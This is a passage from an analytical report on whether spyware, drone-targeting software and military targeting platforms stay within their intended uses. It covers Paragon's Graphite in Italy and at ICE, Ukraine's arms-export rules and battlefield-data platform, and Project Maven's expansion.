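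Italian intelligence had targeted three of the activists, Luca Casarini, Beppe Caccia and David Yambio. Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found the surveillance lawful. The activists dispute the reasons it accepted. Copasir may have seen secret evidence that justified the decision, and outsiders cannot check. But if Copasir was right about the law, Italian intelligence could legally use Graphite on activists, and a seller that relies on its customers to obey their own laws would have had no grounds to object.

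No one has publicly established who used Graphite against the journalists. Paragon told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in June 2025 that it had offered to help determine whether the Italian authorities had used the tool against one of them. The authorities declined, and Paragon ended its contract with the Italian intelligence agencies. The offer suggests that Paragon could not, or would not, check whom its customer had targeted without the customer's agreement.

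Ending the contract cost Paragon money and presumably stopped Italy from using Graphite again, which is the best evidence in the spyware record that a seller's terms can have consequences. Clearview has taken no comparable step against any Ukrainian agency. But Paragon's terms didn't prevent the targeting, and its checks didn't bring the operation to light. WhatsApp exposed it, though it had no say over whom Paragon sold to.

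### The American contract

The FBI ran a pilot with the spyware Pegasus in late 2020 and early 2021, and the Drug Enforcement Administration was using another spyware product, Graphite, by 2022, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Michigan Public. In March 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14093, the main American limit on buying such tools. The text issued by the White House bars an agency from making operational use of commercial spyware if it determines, on credible information, that there is a significant counterintelligence or security risk to the US government, or a significant risk that a foreign government or foreign person will use the spyware improperly.

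Both risks concern foreigners. Neither test depends on whom American agents intend to target, so the order can keep a dangerous supplier out of government without limiting what an agency does with a supplier it accepts. The agency also applies the tests itself.

The sequence at ICE, as Peters's letter and NPR give it, runs as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | ICE signs a $2 million contract with Paragon's US subsidiary, without competition |
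| October 2024 | A stop-work order suspends the contract while the Biden administration checks it against the executive order |
| Late 2024 | AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, buys Paragon to merge it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company it controls |
| August 2025 | The Trump administration lifts the stop-work order |
| 20 January 2026 | ICE closes the contract |
| 1 April 2026 | Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, tells members of Congress that he approved the use of a tool he does not name |
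| May 2026 | The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, says ICE has "no relationship" with Paragon or its buyer |
| July 2026 | Peters demands records and says that earlier requests, from December and January, got no substantive answer |

The limit worked for about ten months. ICE had signed a contract, which is good evidence that it wanted the software, and the review kept the contract frozen. Then a new administration let the contract go ahead without changing the order. This case resembles the limits that held until their author changed them, except that here the people applying the order changed.

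One argument for the reversal is that Paragon had an American owner by August 2025, since the first test in the order is about risks to the US government from the supplier. But Paragon still does its research and development in Israel. The second test is about misuse by a foreign government, and the Italian scandal was public by then. A defender could answer that Paragon had shown it dealt with misuse by dropping Italy. Lyons gave no reasoning on any of this, though he both wanted the tool and judged whether he could have it. In the letter that ICE (2026) sent to Representative Summer Lee, he wrote that he had approved the purchase and operational use, and in the next paragraph that he had certified the tool as posing no significant risk of either kind.

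Lyons defended the use of spyware ten weeks after ICE had closed its only known spyware contract. Lawmakers and reporters took him to mean Graphite, as in CyberScoop's *House Dems decry confirmed ICE usage of Paragon spyware* (2026). The following month, the department denied any relationship with Paragon but would not say whether ICE still had access to Paragon's tools through a third party or was using another vendor. Michigan Public suggests the service may have moved into a larger contract with a company that bundles several products, though NPR found no contract between ICE and REDLattice. ICE may also have bought a different tool, or Lyons may have been describing an approval that was already out of date. The contract's closure is therefore poor evidence that anything restrained ICE.

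### How the list of terrorists grows

Lyons justified the tool by citing "Foreign Terrorist Organizations' thriving exploitation of encrypted communication platforms", especially by groups that traffic fentanyl. In American law, a foreign terrorist organisation is a group that the secretary of state has officially listed as one. The big Mexican drug cartels were not on the list when ICE signed its contract in September 2024, but the Trump administration added cartels and gangs in early 2025. The passage of Paragon's sales document that 404 Media published describes ICE's mission as protecting national security by "enforcing the nation's immigration and customs laws" and does not mention terrorists.

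Sellers had always offered spyware for use against serious crime as well as terrorism, so a fentanyl trafficker was already a permitted target. Suppose a man drives parcels over the border for a cartel. In 2024 he is a smuggling suspect. When the secretary of state lists the cartel as a terrorist organisation in 2025, he becomes a terrorist organisation's employee, although his job is the same and nobody has amended a contract or a licence.

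The investigation then extends to people connected to the driver. Lyons said his investigators look into illicit finance, communication networks and supply chains, among other things. That covers the shop that wires the driver's money and the cousin who lends him the van. The phones of both could help the investigators even if their owners know nothing about the cartel, and they also hold messages from people who have never met the driver.

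In September 2025 President Donald Trump extended the terrorist label to a different sort of group when he declared antifa, a loose left-wing protest movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Failure to Protect* (2026), written by Peters's staff, who are harsh critics of the administration, points out that American law contains no such designation. On its own, the declaration gives an ICE agent no new power. Later that month Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It lets the attorney general recommend the same label for any group whose members engage in activities that meet the definition of domestic terrorism, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. In November 2025 the State Department put four European groups that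 it described as antifa on the foreign terrorist list, where the label does have legal force.

Lyons wrote mainly about fentanyl, but the purpose he gave Congress could now cover an American protester who exchanges messages with one of those four groups. His wording did not need to change, because it refers to a list that the government can lengthen. The government's language has also become looser. Its counterterrorism strategy of May 2026 targets "violent left-wing extremists" alongside cartels and Islamist groups. A visa policy defines "far-left terrorist networks" by their aim to "undermine the political foundations of free and self-governing societies", according to a letter from the policy's opponents in Congress, quoted by Common Dreams. A hostile official could apply that definition to many political movements.

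The administration had reasons for these decisions. Cartels kill people on a scale that few terrorist groups match, and the memorandum followed the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. A government has to be able to add new enemies to its list, since a list fixed in 2001 would have missed Islamic State. But a rule that limits spyware to targets on the list will allow more targets whenever the list grows, and the people adding to it may be thinking about visas or sanctions rather than phone surveillance.

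No public evidence shows that ICE has used spyware on a protester, or on any identified person. Rep. Summer Lee and two colleagues requested information including the targets, the legal analysis and the policy documents, but received none of it, according to her office's *Rep. Summer Lee, Colleagues Slam DHS Response* (2026). In June 2026, Senator Peters proposed an amendment to bar DHS from using spyware like Graphite on US citizens, regardless of who counted as a terrorist. Republicans unanimously voted it down, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters Demands ICE Explain Purchase and Use of Powerful Spyware*.

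### Vetting, cut-offs and court orders

When accused of misuse, spyware sellers point to customers they have refused or dropped, and agencies point to oversight by judges. NSO has also technically blocked its spyware from targeting some countries' telephone numbers.

Vetting can keep spyware from the worst governments, and may well have done so, but it does much less to prevent misuse by a government that passes. Poland, where Brejza was targeted, is a member of the European Union, as are Spain, Hungary, Greece and Italy. Vetting also judges a government only at the time of the sale. ICE signed its contract with Paragon under one president and got permission to proceed under another, who saw different people as enemies.

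A seller can cut off a customer for misuse only after someone discovers it, and in the main cases outsiders did. After Reuters asked about the State Department phones, NSO cancelled the access of "relevant customers", though it said it had no indication that its tools had been used. Paragon acted on Italy after WhatsApp had warned the targets. Paragon also told ICE that an in-house team helps customers reduce "the risk of exposure and attribution". Police need that help to keep real suspects from noticing the surveillance, but it also makes improper targets less likely to find out and make the kind of complaints that sellers have acted on.

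A court order is the strongest of these safeguards, because a judge can refuse a request however the government labels the target. Peters argues that U.S. law enforcement must meet the standards of the federal wiretap law to use a tool like Graphite. That law requires investigators to show a judge probable cause that the target is involved in a listed crime, and giving money to an unpopular movement would not meet that standard.

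It is not known whether ICE gets a judge's approval before using spyware. Lyons promised to comply with "constitutional requirements" and to coordinate with the agency's lawyers. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thinks this wording leaves ICE room to rely on administrative subpoenas, which the agency issues itself. His warning concerns only what the wording allows. A DHS spokesperson told NPR that the department's methods abide by the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The department could dispel Quintin's concern by stating that agents need a warrant, but so far it has not.

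### Holding someone responsible

The threat of punishment might keep spyware sellers and buyers to the licensed use even where nobody checks each target. The one conviction of this kind in Europe came in February 2026, when a Greek court found four executives linked to Intellexa, the company that sold the spyware Predator, guilty. The case took the journalist Thanasis Koukakis almost five years. The four, who include Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended pending appeal. Nobody has identified the people who ordered the surveillance. Two months before the verdict, the US Treasury lifted its sanctions on three senior Intellexa figures, including one of the four.

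International rules are even weaker. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for tighter safeguards in member states, notice to people who had been under surveillance, and a fund for victims' legal costs. Saskia Bricmont, a Green member of the inquiry committee behind the request, told Rijtano that "nothing has been done". Britain and France started a wider effort, the Pall Mall Process, in February 2024, and in April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states on how they buy, use and oversee commercial hacking tools. The code is voluntary, and governments that sign it still decide for themselves who is a legitimate target. It is also untested, as there is no known case of it stopping a government that wanted to go further.

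Smalley (2026), in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*, reports that REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq stock exchange around the end of 2026, after twelve months in which it and the spyware firm Paragon earned $267 million, up 29% on the year before. Jen Roberts, who studies the spyware market at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects the disclosure rules for public companies to make accountability easier, but she thinks the listing is a bad sign for efforts to curb the spread of these tools. The rules cover revenue and business risks but do not require the company to disclose whose phones its customers hacked.

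## Has drone-targeting software built for Ukraine's war stayed in it?

Clearview and the spyware makers sold finished products to governments and could control how buyers used them only through their terms and, sometimes, by switching them off. By contrast, Ukrainian companies build much of the drone hardware on Ukraine's side of the front, and Ukrainian soldiers record the footage that trains the software. For almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion, the government also allowed hardly any weapons exports. These restrictions applied to drones with and without AI, so most of the evidence about them concerns drones in general.

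### What the software does

The pilot of a small attack drone steers by the video that its camera sends over a radio link. The enemy jams that link where it can, and Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, blame this weakness for most failed missions. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish its flight without the link. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then finds the same object in each new frame, measures how far it has drifted in the picture, and corrects the course. The simplest version does not classify the object, so it would follow whatever the pilot marked.

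Automatic target detection does the classifying. People mark the tanks, trucks and soldiers in many video frames, and training adjusts the model's weights until its marks match theirs. The model can then mark objects in unlabelled footage. The Ukrainian army's battlefield-management system, DELTA, includes a tool of this kind called Vezha. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that Vezha runs on roughly 50,000 video streams and helps to find thousands of potential targets a month. Yurii Myronenko, the defence ministry's inspector general, told the outlet that the AI recommends a strike and the operator decides. A drone with both functions could in principle strike without the operator. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was digital minister when Clearview made its offer and has been defence minister since January 2026, says that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous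 systems".

A government that wants to keep this technology at home has to control several things that can leave the country separately. Airframes are shipped as physical goods, so customs officers can count them. The tracking software can run on another maker's drone. The detection model is a file, and anyone with the footage can train a new one without seeing a Ukrainian drone. Crews also have knowledge that isn't in any file, such as how to make interceptor drones work with long-range radars.

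### A ban that may never have been law

Ukrainian law never contained an outright ban on arms exports, according to Matviienko (2026) in *The Red Tape of Ukraine’s Semi-Open Arms Exports*, although most reports say that Ukraine banned them in 2022. Exporters needed approval from an interagency commission under the National Security and Defence Council, and the commission either did not meet or rejected every application. Adamowski (2026), in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up*, reports instead that the law requires arms makers to deliver their entire output to Ukraine's forces. On either account, Ukraine exported almost nothing except components for weapons it had delivered earlier.

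Supporters of the ban argued that selling weapons abroad would leave fewer for soldiers at the front, and that donors would ask why they should help a country with arms to spare. Officials also worried, with reason, that makers would prefer foreign customers, who pay more. In June 2026 a Ukrainian army unit contracted to buy small attack drones at about $513 each, while the Pentagon set a price of $4,500 for drones with similar specifications (Laichter 2026, *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper*).

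The export ban became harder to defend as the industry's capacity grew beyond what its only customer, the state, was buying. OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026), an analysis by a Polish state think tank, puts the industry's capacity for 2026 at about $50 billion and the state's purchases at no more than $13 billion. In October 2025, 51% of drone makers were considering moving production abroad. Russian strikes were the main reason, but 61% of these companies also mentioned the export restrictions.

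In February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran attacked the Gulf monarchies with missiles and with Shaheds, drones that fly into their targets. The Gulf states launched about 800 Patriot missiles in the first three days, more than Ukraine had received in four years, according to an article from the Moshe Dayan Center (2026), a research institute in Tel Aviv. A Patriot interceptor costs millions of dollars, while a Shahed costs tens of thousands. Ukraine was already shooting down Shaheds every night with interceptor drones that cost $1,000 to $2,000.

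Three Ukrainian producers said that the United States, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had repeatedly asked for these interceptors (Kullab and Arhirova, 2026, *The U.S. and Gulf states have made repeated requests*). The manufacturer General Cherry, whose interceptor had brought down several hundred Shaheds, said it could be ready to help within days and could make tens of thousands a month. Its spokesman said the company wanted to share them, but the decision lay with the government. In mid-April, according to Matviienko, the government was still approving only joint production lines, not sales of finished weapons.

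By the strict test, the ban held. Rich buyers in urgent need wanted to get past it, and a maker was willing and able to supply them, but the sales did not happen. It would be hard to find a private company's terms of use that have withstood comparable pressure. The ban probably held because the government that imposed it was also the makers' main customer. President Volodymyr Zelensky warned firms producing interceptors abroad "behind the state's back" that they could lose their state contracts.

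The ban stopped companies from selling but did not bind the government. When Washington asked for help against Shaheds, Zelensky ordered Ukrainian equipment and experts deployed, and the details are classified. He also proposed trading interceptor drones for the Patriot missiles Ukraine lacked. The ban left the state as the only party able to bargain, and by 2026 that was perhaps as good a reason to keep it as the needs of the front.

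### The government opens the door

Kyiv had been planning to loosen its export ban before the Iran war. Zelensky announced "controlled export" in September 2025, and the commission met in February 2026 for the first time in more than eight months. The first wartime licences followed within days, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian arms producers receive first wartime export licences, Kyiv says* (12 February 2026). Livingstone's *Blacklists, corruption and frontline needs* (2026) reports Zelensky's statement that by May Ukraine had signed four government-to-government export contracts and was pursuing about 20 more.

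The first finished combat drone to get an export permit was the F10, an attack drone made by F-Drones. On 1 July 2026 the State Service for Export Control allowed the company to sell it to the American armed forces (РБК-Україна, *F-Drones вперше в Україні отримала дозвіл на експорт дронів*, 2026). F-Drones told Interfax-Ukraine that the permit followed a favourable conclusion from the commission. The United States received 2,000 of the drones that month (Udinmwen, *US quietly receives 2,000 Ukrainian attack drones from Ukraine*, 2026) and ordered more in October (24 Канал, *Українська компанія F-Drones отримала додаткове замовлення на поставку до США безпілотників F10*, 2026). The limit on finished drones is therefore one of those that held until whoever set them changed them.

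On the day of the F10 permit, the cabinet also approved Resolution 875, which created a second, faster route and came into force on 8 July. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the conditions. The faster route is open only to countries that have signed a "Drone Deal", an agreement with Ukraine on making, supplying or jointly developing drones and other defence technology. The contract must be worth more than 15 million hryvnias (about $340,000) unless it is for components.

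| | Commission route | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A 17-member interagency commission and the export control service | The export control service, after asking the defence ministry and three security and intelligence agencies |
| If an agency does not answer | The application waits | The agency counts as having agreed |
| Time allowed | 90 days | 30 days |
| Which buyers | Judged case by case | Drone Deal partners on a list from the foreign ministry |
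| Which goods | Judged case by case | Anything not on a list of critical goods |
| Results | 80 decisions by April 2026, and the F10 permit in July | No permit by early October 2026 |

The second row shows the biggest change in principle. Officials could stop every export under the ban by doing nothing, but on the fast track an intelligence agency that does nothing has approved the export. An overworked official can therefore allow a weapon to be exported without reading the application. If an agency objects, it sends the application back to the commission.

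Official inaction has so far blocked the fast track too. The foreign ministry's list of eligible countries and the defence ministry's list of critical goods were both unfinished in late September, Laichter reports, so makers didn't know what they could sell or to whom. The export control service told him there were "no mechanisms or instruments" for carrying out the procedure. Business Censor asked four companies that already work with foreign partners, and none had used the fast track (*Government expands arms export opportunities*, 2026).

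Makers also object to the state's charge of 20% on finished products and 30% on components. Laichter gives the example of a Ukrainian sensor that costs $120 to make and competes with a Chinese one priced at $150. If the Ukrainian maker matches the Chinese price, the charge takes $45 and leaves $105, less than the sensor cost to make.

LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026) reports that the commission stopped work for more than a month over the summer after the security council got a new secretary, and did not get a new head until 9 September. Zelensky approved a new list of members in early October, LB.ua reported. Nobody seems to have announced a fast-track permit since then. The delay keeps drones in Ukraine, but no one designed it as a limit, and it will end when two ministries finish their lists.

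### What a buyer has to promise

The older procedure requires an end-user certificate, in which the recipient country promises not to re-export and accepts checks after delivery. Resolution 875 requires more for technology. The importing state must guarantee that nobody will pass the technology on without Ukraine's written consent, that factories will make only the agreed quantities, and that Ukraine will be told about changes to the design or software. If the partner sells the resulting products to a third country, 20% of their value goes to Ukraine's budget, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*. Companies with Russian owners or executives cannot take part.

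These conditions are tighter than those in the British undertaking form, but almost all of them concern who may have the technology. They do not name an enemy or a theatre of war, and the agreements run for ten years, so they will probably outlast the war with Russia. As far as the published terms show, a Drone Deal partner would not need Kyiv's permission to use Ukrainian drones in a conflict of its own. Nor would the United States, which bought its F10s while it was a party to the war with Iran.

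The conditions are also all untested, because there has been little time for anyone to challenge them. РНБО України's *Drone Deal* (2026), a security council notice from 2 July, reports six signed agreements and more than 20 interested states. The defence ministry's list from the same week includes only the Netherlands, Lithuania and Latvia, along with Denmark as a partner already at work.

### Companies that moved first

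A company that could not export a drone could sometimes arrange for a company abroad to make it. SkyFall, a Ukrainian firm, ranked first in the opening round of the Pentagon's billion-dollar competition for small attack drones in March 2026. It had entered with a British partner, Skycutter, which Matviienko thinks may have been a way around the export restrictions. General Cherry, still waiting for permission to sell interceptors to the Gulf, announced at the end of March that Wilcox Industries would produce its drones in the United States.

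Other firms had set up foreign branches long before. Matviienko says these are in effect Western companies, Ukrainian only in origin, because entities abroad fully control their legal and operational structures. Some makers also register their patents and designs outside Ukraine, either because they doubt that Ukrainian law will protect their intellectual property or because investors insist on it. OSW doubts that such firms will accept more control from Kyiv now, and their foreign partners may resist it too. The government could punish the firms by cancelling orders, but some of them supply the long-range drones that Ukraine uses to strike deep inside Russia.

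This is a clear case of use moving elsewhere. The ban stopped goods at the Ukrainian border, but the know-how left when a company moved abroad. Much of this production serves Ukraine. Frontline Robotics, a Ukrainian maker, got the commission's approval to transfer technology to a joint venture with the German company Quantum Systems. The venture's factory in Germany mainly supplies Ukrainian troops and is hard for missiles to reach. TAF Industries, which has signed memoranda on joint ventures with German and Polish firms, told Business Censor that its arrangements involve no "complete transfer of technology". But a factory that can make drones for Ukraine's army during the war can make them for other buyers afterwards, and a company that moved without a Ukrainian permit has made Kyiv no promise about that.

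A foreign buyer can also try to buy into the company itself. The Moshe Dayan Center cites a March 2026 report that Ukraine's antimonopoly committee had not approved a $760 million deal for EDGE, an Emirati state defence group, to take 30% of Fire Point, which makes long-range drones and missiles. Competition authorities don't usually make arms-control decisions, but with a company this size, a refusal could matter more than an export permit.

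### Crews in the Gulf

Ukraine sent experts to the Gulf months before any finished Ukrainian drone had an export permit. In the second week of March 2026, it sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). About a month into the war, more than 200 were in the Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, according to The Soufan Center's *Global Demand for Ukraine’s Drone and Counterdrone Expertise and Technology* (2026).

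The specialists may have mattered more than the drones. A Shahed interceptor is useless unless a radar finds the target in time and the crew knows how to reach it. Several Ukrainian makers told Kullab and Arhirova that they could easily supply more interceptors, but that training crews would be the hard part. Ukrainian advisers in the Gulf soon criticised the "thoughtless" use of $3 million missiles against Shaheds, the Moshe Dayan Center reports. Oleh Katkov, the editor of the Ukrainian trade publication Defense Express, pointed out that Ukraine has no surplus of soldiers at the front, so sending the specialists was a sacrifice.

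It is less clear what Ukraine got in return. The Soufan Center describes ten-year agreements under which the three states would supply oil, diesel and missile interceptors. The Moshe Dayan Center considers the agreements memoranda with no binding financial obligations and leaves open whether any Patriots will arrive.

The government chose to send its specialists abroad, so no limit on the movement of people failed. It can call them home, but the Saudi or Emirati crews they trained will keep the skill. Those crews can teach others, and that teaching cannot be traced by serial number as a re-exported drone can. Kyiv has not published any conditions on how the crews may use their training. Katkov said in March that the real expertise "exists only in Ukraine", but each course that Ukrainian instructors finish spreads some of it abroad.

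### The footage stays, but the model?

Also on 12 March, Fedorov announced that allies could train AI on Ukraine's battlefield data. The growing collection holds millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights. Some videos show attacks on vehicles and soldiers, including a soldier who jumps aside and a driver who swerves to escape a drone. Foreign armies have little comparable footage. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that American and Israeli footage comes largely from overhead surveillance and from wars against much weaker opponents.

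Partners do not receive this footage. Developers submit code for training and checking a model to the defence ministry's platform, and the ministry's computers run it on the images. Developers "cannot copy or extract the data itself", Myronenko told UNITED24 Media, and major firms audit the platform's security every year. A single centre in the ministry controls access and can withdraw it.

The design protects Ukraine's bargaining position at least as much as its secrets. Partners would no longer need Ukraine if they had a copy of the archive, but they have to return to the platform for every new round of training. Because the war keeps producing new images, a partner that quarrels with Kyiv will see its models go out of date.

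The limit on the footage appears untested. Reuters reports that allies and companies wanted the datasets and got this arrangement instead, but there is no public case of a partner demanding a copy and being refused, or trying to smuggle one out. The technical barrier also has a weakness, because a model file can be large enough to store some of the images it was trained on, and the partner writes the code that fills it. The ministry therefore has to inspect what leaves the platform as carefully as what enters.

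It is unclear from public descriptions of the platform whether the trained weights leave it. They probably do, at least in some cases, because Fedorov presented the platform as a way for allies to build their own drone software, and an ally would gain little from training a model it could never take away. Steckler and Winter-Levy also assume that partners have the models when they argue that partners will need new data to keep them current. The weights might instead stay with the ministry for use only by Ukraine's forces, which would fit Fedorov's hope of getting better models for the war against Russia.

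If a model's weights leave, no published term governs what happens to them. Resolution 875 might apply, since it covers military technologies and a model that finds soldiers in drone video seems to be one. The partner would then need written consent to pass the model on. But the partner can reply that it wrote the code and that the footage, the only Ukrainian contribution, never moved. Even if Ukraine won that argument, the partner's own army could still use the model in any war. Models are therefore the weakest point in Ukraine's control, and nobody has broken a limit on them because there seems to be none.

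Some targeting software goes out of date quickly, which partly limits its reuse outside the war, as a rule might have done. Russia and Ukraine change their drones and tactics from month to month, so a model trained to spot this spring's Russian drones may be of little use next year. Models that target people stay useful for longer, because a man running from a drone looks much the same in any country and will in ten years.

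Human approval is another limit that may not carry over to other users of the software. Ukraine's ministry insists that a human approves each strike, and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. But human approval is a practice of the Ukrainian army, and the model works the same without it. No published description of the platform mentions a requirement that partners keep a person involved in the decision.

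### What Ukraine could not control

Foreign companies have tested their own drones in Ukraine and can sell the improved versions wherever their own governments allow. In November 2025 a Polish soldier handled Merops, an AI-guided interceptor system already used in Ukraine, at a NATO firing demonstration in Poland. Quantum Systems, the German partner of Frontline Robotics, makes a reconnaissance drone with AI that Ukraine also uses. Ukraine's export ban never applied to these products. In Ukraine their makers could see within days whether a system worked, and they took home what they learned, which was surely part of why they came.

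Russia has also been learning from the war. It produces a version of Iran's Shahed drone called the Geran, which it launches against Ukraine by the hundred and keeps modifying. According to the Moshe Dayan Center, Iran then drew on Russian technology and tactics from the war for its massed attacks on American bases and Gulf refineries in 2026. The article does not specify the technology, so it is unclear whether it included targeting software. The tactics had improved greatly by the time Iran used them in the Middle East, and Ukrainian crews followed them there. Kyiv could not have prevented this exchange between Russia and Iran by keeping its own drones at home.

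### Defence against drones, and attack

The strongest reason for Ukraine to share what it has is that Russia's partners will get the attacking methods anyway. After five weeks of war, the Gulf states had used up about 80% of their most advanced Patriot interceptors, while Iran still had many of its drones. A cheap interceptor and a trained crew protect the people in a city whoever governs it. Ukraine also gets money, fuel and possibly missiles in return. Steckler and Winter-Levy warn that if it refuses too often, its partners will build their own alternatives and Ukraine will lose what influence it has.

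That argument holds for interceptors, because software that recognises only flying drones is not much help in hunting people. It doesn't hold for attack drones or for models trained on videos of soldiers under fire. Yet the first finished Ukrainian drones to get an export permit were attack drones, and the footage on the platform shows many strikes by drones of that kind. Ukraine could have let interceptors and crews go abroad first and held the rest back for longer. The ministry's list of critical goods, when finished, may make some such distinction, although the test for the list is whether an export would harm Ukraine's own defence, not whether it would harm the people it is used against.

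Some makers already see a market beyond the war. Yaroslav Filimonov, who runs the jammer company Kvertus, told Business Censor that he expects growing demand for protection against drones at borders, at large facilities and in cities, and his company's expansion abroad does not depend on the fighting ending. BlueBird Tech, which makes drones, jammers and drone detectors, sells to Ukraine's National Police. The police have combat units at the front, so those sales may be part of the war effort, but they could as easily be for ordinary policing, and nothing on the public record shows which.

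## Did targeting platforms built for one campaign stay with it?

Targeting platforms are software that picks out possible targets from drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls, maps and written reports, and shows them to a commander. The best-known ones are each linked to a particular campaign: the American Project Maven to the war against Islamic State, Palantir's software in Ukraine to the defence against Russia, and a group of Israeli programs to Gaza.

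### Project Maven's first task

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Some recorded around the clock without anyone ever watching the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up a team to automate part of the analysts' work.

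Work's memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team the "first task" of speeding up the analysis of drone video "in support of the Defeat-ISIS campaign". The team would label footage, train software to detect and classify objects and raise alerts, and fit the software into existing systems in 90-day rounds. By July it was working on 38 classes of object that the Department of Defense said it needed to detect "especially in the fight against" Islamic State. In December the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the team's technology was already in use against Islamic State.

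The memo mentions Islamic State only as part of the team's first task. Once that succeeded, the team was to move similar technology into "other defense intelligence mission areas" and take over the department's existing intelligence projects that used AI. The memo has no end date and does not bar anyone from using the software against another enemy.

In its budget sheet for fiscal year 2020, the Department of Defense justified Maven by citing both the campaign against Islamic State and the National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia first. The department requested all of the $221 million from its ordinary budget and none from the separate fund for overseas wars. Maven continued after Islamic State lost the last of its territory in Syria in March 2019.

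### From labelling video to ordering strikes

Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. Officers now use the Maven Smart System, a platform that is largely Palantir's. CSIS distinguishes it from Maven as a whole, which also includes the software that recognises targets in images and passes its findings to the platform. So the platform that later spread to other commands and countries is not quite what Work's team set out to build.

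In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Image-recognition models search live drone video and satellite pictures and put a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst checks the label. The box also appears on a map that shows friendly forces and civilians. When a user selects a target, the software ranks nearby aircraft and other weapons by how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it needs. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

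Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the main targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Palantir has since added large language models that answer analysts' questions in plain English and suggest courses of action.

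In 2017 the software was meant to save analysts from watching video, and nine years later it also proposes which weapon to use. This fits Koops's account of function creep, but Work had listed better "military decision-making" among the team's aims, a phrase broad enough to cover all the later uses.

### Iran, NATO and the National Guard

Maven's biggest campaign so far has been against Iran, which the 2017 memo didn't mention. The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). CSIS puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what it thinks was possible before. Stanley gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), an average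 of about 340 a day, or roughly a third of the first day's total.

Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many officers work in parallel and some targets may have been on file for years, so this figure doesn't measure how long anyone considered each one. But the pace makes the quality of those approvals more important. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The officials' general remarks about Maven don't establish whether the software had any part in the strike.

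The platform's user base grew with the war. In May 2024 a five-year contract had extended access to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). These commands are the headquarters that run American military operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. Later figures come mostly from officials and Palantir.

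| When | Users | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | – | $221 million requested for the whole project | Department of Defense |
| May 2024 | "thousands" planned | contract worth up to $480 million | Albon; LexisNexis |
| May 2025 | more than 20,000 | ceiling raised to $1.3 billion | CSIS; LexisNexis |
| January 2026 | about 50,000 | – | Harper |
| September 2026 | more than 100,000 | – | Harper |
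| Fiscal 2027 | – | $2.3 billion requested, shared with a second platform | CSIS |

From May 2025 the number of Maven users doubled about every seven months, close to the six months Palantir claims. The earlier counts are less reliable. 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir’s Maven AI as a core military system* puts the 20,000 at four times the March 2024 figure, which implies about 5,000 users then. But also in 2024, Palantir's chief technology officer told a congressional committee that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, so he was probably counting users more broadly.

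3DTested also describes growth "from $480 million to $10 billion in 14 months", but the two figures measure different things. The $10 billion is the ceiling of an Army agreement that combined 75 existing Palantir contracts into one, and only some of what the Army may buy under it relates to targeting.

The platform itself did move to organisations that were not fighting a war. NATO bought a version for the command that runs its operations. NCIA, the alliance's technology agency, boasts in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) that the purchase took only six months from stating the requirement. The price is secret, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). Janes reported that the software was already running at NATO's military headquarters in Belgium and at a second command in the Netherlands. Poland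 followed in November 2026 with its own five-year, $300 million contract, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026).

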